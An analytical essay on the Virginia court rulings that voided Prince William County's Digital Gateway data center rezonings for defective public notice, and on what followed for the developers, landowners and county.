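The plaintiffs' main precedent was *Glazebrook v. Board of Supervisors* (2003), in which the Supreme Court of Virginia held Spotsylvania County's zoning changes void ab initio because the county's notice had left out the summary that the law then required. The county had argued that one of the challengers knew about the hearings, but the court did not mention this. Raphael thought the omission was significant because both sides had argued the point. He found the same omission in two later cases about missing summaries, from Loudoun County in 2005 and Arlington County in 2024.

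Silence is weaker support than a direct ruling, so Raphael also had to explain why the Board's two cases did not control the outcome. He said *Norfolk 102* concerned individual notice to two businesses, not advertising to the public. The opinion, on the Virginia courts' website, supports the Board slightly more than that description suggests, because the bars had complained of "inadequate public notice" of an agenda item. But the justices said in a footnote that the statute's advertising rules do not cover agenda items, so the case is still a poor guide to defective advertising.

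*Drewry* was harder to distinguish. Raphael described it as a dispute about written notice to neighbors and pointed out that the newspaper notices had met the timing rules. He did not discuss Drewry's other complaint, that the notices for two hearings did not name a physical place where people could read the documents. That complaint was about advertising and resembled the one about the missing drafts in Prince William. Humphreys had answered it by holding that the statute gives nobody a right to sue "independent of a violation of the claimant's own notice rights." Raphael said he would not read *Drewry* as creating a major exception "without saying so," when none of the earlier advertising cases had suggested one.

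### The case against strict compliance

Raphael acknowledged the objection that missing a deadline by one day voids a county's ordinance and may waste months of work by its staff and the developer.

Builders had already made a broader version of this argument in another case. The Supreme Court of Virginia struck down Fairfax County's new zoning ordinance in 2023 because of how the county had adopted it, and the Home Builders Association of Virginia (2023) then asked the court to limit the effects of its decision. The association said its members, their lenders and their title insurers had "relied in good faith" on approvals from local governments and would now face uncertainty about many other projects.

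That concern is weaker here because the Board knew about the complaint before it voted but refused to postpone the hearing, and because both groups sued within the time limit.

At oral argument, the developers' lawyer suggested that the Board could not have postponed the hearing. A county ordinance gives the Board one year to act on a rezoning application unless the applicant agrees to more time, and the lawyer implied that the developers had not agreed. Raphael rejected this argument because the developers had never raised it before. He also noted that the year restarts whenever an applicant changes its application, and all three applicants had done so after the planning commission's hearing in November 2023.

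Raphael answered the objection mainly by arguing that the legislature had chosen an exact rule. It could have required only reasonable notice or "substantial" compliance, as it did for local governments that want to abandon a secondary road. Instead, it specified how and when to advertise a zoning ordinance, knowing that courts had voided ordinances over mistakes in advertising them. Local governments knew this too, and Albemarle County, also in Virginia, includes the rule in its land-use law handbook. Raphael worried that if courts excused violations, other counties would become less careful.

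*Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), the law firm Williams Mullen's analysis of the decision, warns developers that "relatively minor, technical defects" can now undo an approval of any size. That is a fair description of the errors in the dates, but it fits the missing drafts less well, because a resident who responded to the December 2 notice could not read what the Board was planning to adopt.

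Petersen called Irving's decision "one of the most courageous legal decisions of our lifetime" (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). Raphael presented the outcome as an ordinary application of the notice rules. He wrote that the court should not take sides in the debate about data centers and that judges should apply the rules "without a thumb on the scale" for or against a particular project.

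The panel also reversed Hudson's decision on the notice claim in the Burke suit. Because Hudson was ruling on a demurrer, he had to accept the plaintiffs' version of the facts unless the documents clearly contradicted it. They had alleged that the Board only "inquired" about buying the November 28 notice and never completed the purchase. The documents, including the *Post*'s email asking the clerk to confirm the order, supported them. The panel would normally have sent the case back to the circuit court, but it entered final judgment because the rezonings the Burke plaintiffs wanted to overturn were already void.

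## What followed for the developers, the landowners and the county

Irving's ruling of August 7, 2025 came during the Board's summer recess. Before the supervisors could meet, the county attorney filed one motion to clarify the ruling and another to pause it until they returned on September 9. In the Occoquan District's *Statement on Judge Irving's Ruling*, Supervisor Kenny Boddye described both motions as routine. Critics in both parties wanted the Board to let the ruling stand. Danica Roem, a Democratic state senator, said the Board should "cut its losses," Potomac Local News reported. Instead, the Board joined the developers in appealing.

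During the appeal, a partial stay of November 17, 2025 suspended some effects of Irving's judgment but still barred the developers from construction and any work that disturbed the land. When the Court of Appeals ruled against the project on March 31, 2026, it continued the stay to cover a possible appeal to the Supreme Court of Virginia, according to Potomac Local News.

### The county's withdrawal

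On April 14, two weeks after that ruling, the supervisors met in closed session and then voted unanimously to drop the county's appeals. By then the county had spent $1.72 million defending the rezonings, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). Under the resolution, the county attorney would make further court filings only if a court required them.

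The supervisors said little about the reasons for their vote. An aide to Deshundra Jefferson, the Board's chair, told The Washington Times (2026) that the county could not comment further while the case was in court. Victor Angry, who had made the motion to approve the rezonings in 2023, referred questions to the data center companies. David Duncan of the American Battlefield Trust interpreted the vote as a sign that the Board had come to see the rezonings as illegal.

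Mac Haddow, the president of the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, thought the county should never have had to pay for the case. He said the "obvious solution" in 2023 was to advertise the hearing again. The county attorney, Michelle Robl, had warned the supervisors that November that opponents could challenge the advertising and argue that any approval was invalid, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). An internal county email of November 30, 2023 also included the reassurance that "County staff did everything properly," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (2026), though Irving later found the opposite.

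### Compass gives up and QTS appeals alone

The developers had until April 30 to appeal to the Supreme Court of Virginia. Compass dropped out on April 28. Its president, AJ Byers, blamed "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles," according to Bisnow's *Developer Abandons Massive Virginia Data Center Plan After Court Ruling*. The two developers had already put tens of millions of dollars into the project.

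Byers did not say which hurdles he meant. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a dispute over state tax breaks was one factor in the decision. Virginia exempts data center operators from its 5.3 percent sales tax on servers and software, at an estimated cost of $1.6 billion a year. The state Senate wanted to start phasing out the exemption, which mattered to the company because it planned to build and equip its campus over about two decades.

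QTS filed its appeal less than three hours before the deadline. It argued that the plaintiffs had been "fully aware" of the rezonings and that the Court of Appeals had relied on "highly technical notice provisions that harmed no one," according to Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Files Appeal To Save Massive Virginia Data Center Campus*. It also called the decision to nullify the rezonings "unprecedented" and said Virginia would lose investment and jobs.

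The first of these arguments repeated the actual notice defense that the Court of Appeals had rejected. The claim that nobody was harmed was hard to reconcile with Kara Klaas's testimony about her visit to the clerk's office. The American Battlefield Trust told the justices that QTS seemed to think the project's size "should overawe both its opponents and the legal notice requirements," according to the trust's news release.

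QTS had no right to a full hearing. According to Kraft's *What's next for the Digital Gateway data center appeal*, QTS's lawyers would first have a short session before three justices, without the plaintiffs' lawyers. The court could then refuse the case.

The Oak Valley plaintiffs filed their written opposition on May 21. They defended the Court of Appeals' reading of the law and raised a new objection based on the county's withdrawal. The Board no longer sought to restore the rezonings, and the plaintiffs argued that the court could not help QTS "without also ordering the Board to implement the rezonings." A ruling without the Board as a party would therefore be only an "advisory opinion," they said, according to Bisnow's *Landowners Urge Virginia Top Court To Pass On Blackstone's Digital Gateway Fight*.

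If the justices had agreed, QTS would have lost regardless of whether the lower courts had read the notice rules correctly. QTS could plausibly answer that reversing the judgment would revive the ordinances without new action by the Board. The court never decided the question because QTS withdrew its petition on July 2.

QTS told the court that it had decided "after careful consideration" to terminate the project and planned a responsible wind-down, Potomac Local News reported in *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). It gave no specific reason. QTS also pointed to a $5 billion investment in central Virginia, according to Reuters' *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). Chap Petersen, the lawyer for the Burke plaintiffs, called the outcome "essentially a miracle."

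### The landowners who had agreed to sell

Nearly 100 residents had signed sale agreements with the developers, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). Many had been waiting since 2022. Mary Ann Ghadban, a Pageland Lane landowner who had persuaded many of her neighbors to join the project, had agreed to sell her land to QTS if the Board rezoned it.

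Owners who had signed sale contracts could not easily back out. One seller, Pageland, refused to sign proffers that QTS needed for its rezoning application. GW Acquisition Co., a QTS affiliate, sued in September 2023, and federal judge Leonie Brinkema granted it preliminary relief on October 6. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) noted that this was the second time Brinkema had intervened to make Pageland sign documents for the sale. She had issued a temporary restraining order against the company in March 2022.

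A dispute between the same two companies reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which issued its opinion in June 2025. The caption of *GW Acquisition Co., LLC v. Pageland Limited Liability Company* (2025) lists Ghadban on the same side as GW Acquisition Co. By April 2026 she was suing QTS herself.

Ghadban and other owners wanted to get out of their agreements. In their federal suit, they claim that QTS broke its obligations by completing a purchase from one family without closing on the other sellers' land. QTS's affiliate filed its own suit, claiming that the owners were trying to back out of binding contracts.

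In June 2026 the federal court paused Ghadban's suit until the Supreme Court of Virginia resolved the Oak Valley case. It also ordered the parties to report on the state case by October 30, as Potomac Local News noted in *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused*. QTS's withdrawal removed the reason for the pause almost four months before that date. The withdrawal did not resolve the owners' claim that QTS had broken the contracts while the project was still active.

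Owners who were not in dispute with the developers also lost out. Potomac Local News reported that Compass's exit would probably end contracts that had kept more than 90 owners "in limbo." According to Broadband Breakfast, the land had more than doubled in value since the project became public, which raised the owners' property taxes. Because the rezonings were void from the start, almost all of the land went back to agricultural zoning. The owners had paid taxes on values that reflected a sale they might never make. One owner said in May 2026 that the families along Pageland Lane were asking what to do next, "and I hear about 100 different ideas."

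### What the county lost and what stayed in place

The courts voided the three rezonings but left the comprehensive plan amendment of November 2022 in place, as All Virginia News noted in November 2026. The county's long-range plan therefore still marked the land for data centers, and a developer could still apply to rezone it. The amendment would help such an application but would not oblige the Board to approve it.

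How much tax revenue the county gave up is hard to say, because the published forecasts differ so much:

| Forecast | Who gave it | Amount per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $400 million a year after 20 years | Tim LeClerc, the county's deputy finance director | $400 million, once built |
| $336 million over 15 years | LeClerc, as reported by Broadband Breakfast | $22.4 million on average |
| $500 million over two decades | The developers | $25 million on average |

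Even if revenue rose steadily from zero to $400 million a year over 20 years, the county would collect about $2.25 billion in the first 15 years and $4 billion over all 20. LeClerc's $336 million would make more sense as annual revenue about 15 years into construction, although Broadband Breakfast presented it as a total.

LeClerc had doubts about the larger figure. He conceded in emails that the numbers were fallible because the county's analysis was so simple. Lyver, a critic of the project, attached those emails to his own financial study. Lyver thought the county had also left out about $2 billion in spending on roads, parks, a fire station and other items. He predicted that the project would bring no net revenue until 2051, according to Bristow Beat's *Financial Study Predicts Prince William Digital Gateway Won't Provide Positive Tax Revenue*.

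The county's tax revenue from other data centers rose from $166.4 million in tax year 2023 to $280.2 million in 2024, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*. Ann Wheeler, the former chair, says the budget for fiscal year 2027 projects about $550 million, compared with about $65 million in fiscal year 2020. In 2023, the $400 million forecast for the Digital Gateway was four times what the county expected from all its data centers, but it is now well below what Wheeler says they will bring in without the project.

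The county also avoided the power lines and 14 substations that the campus would have needed. Estimates of the campus's electricity use vary almost as much as the revenue forecasts. Bisnow gave a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, while Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated 3 to 6 gigawatts and the American Battlefield Trust up to 9.

The Board continued to restrict data centers after QTS withdrew. Five days later, on July 7, 2026, it unanimously rejected Dulles Cloud South, another very large data center proposal. In *Rep. Subramanyam Statement on PWC Board of Supervisors' Vote* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from the area, welcomed the vote and cited residents' concerns about energy costs and water. On September 22 the Board voted to end automatic approvals, which had let some data centers go ahead without a vote by the supervisors.

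The notice rulings did not require either decision, but public opinion across the state had also been turning against new data centers. In a Washington Post-Schar School poll published in April 2026, 59 percent of Virginia voters opposed them, up from 24 percent in 2023. Prince William still had 55 data centers in June 2026, with at least 46 more planned.

### The notice rules after the ruling

The Virginia legislature amended the zoning notice law again in 2024 and 2025, and the county replaced its outdated timetable in November 2024. These changes came too late for the Digital Gateway because the courts applied the rules in force in December 2023. The Code of Virginia also requires newspapers to post public notices on their own websites and on a free statewide site when the notices first appear in print. This requirement would not have helped on November 28, 2023, because the *Post* printed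 no notice that day.

QTS's withdrawal left standing the Court of Appeals' published opinion, which Virginia's circuit courts have to follow. A county clerk should therefore get a newspaper's confirmation of every notice order and have the draft ordinance ready before the first notice runs. Local governments should also check their own ordinances for deadlines that state law no longer contains.

Developers face a risk they do not control, because the locality places the notices. Williams Mullen pointed out that a challenge from one nearby landowner with a particular harm may be enough to void an approval. A developer can reduce that risk by checking the notices and the draft ordinance before the hearing and agreeing to a postponement if anything is wrong. A few weeks' delay would normally cost far less than two years of litigation, unless the developer expects to lose the vote by waiting.

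### A notice error or an election

People still disagree about why the project failed. Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) emphasized the "bureaucratic blunder," and Broadband Breakfast wrote that the opponents had won on "a technicality." Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project itself." She told Northern Virginia Magazine that voters had removed the project's supporters from the Board by the time of the court ruling and that the new Board would not have approved the project again.

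The dates partly support the first explanation, because the election alone did not stop the Digital Gateway. Jefferson took over as chair in January 2024, but the rezonings stayed in force until Irving voided them 19 months later. The county then appealed and kept defending the project until April 2026.

Merritt also overstates how much the Board had changed. Of the four supervisors who voted for the rezonings in 2023, Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) still lists Angry and Andrea Bailey as members, but not Wheeler or Margaret Franklin. It also lists Tom Gordy, who complained as a planning commissioner in 2023 that the project was being rushed to a lame-duck board.

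Her argument about a second vote is stronger. A county can usually fix a notice error by advertising again and holding another hearing, so the courts' rulings did not have to end the project. But the rezonings had passed by one vote, and Wheeler, who cast it, had been replaced by an opponent of the project. By April 2026 even Angry and Bailey had voted to stop defending the rezonings in court.

The election also helps explain why nobody corrected the error, because the supporters would have lost Wheeler's vote if the decision had been postponed into January.
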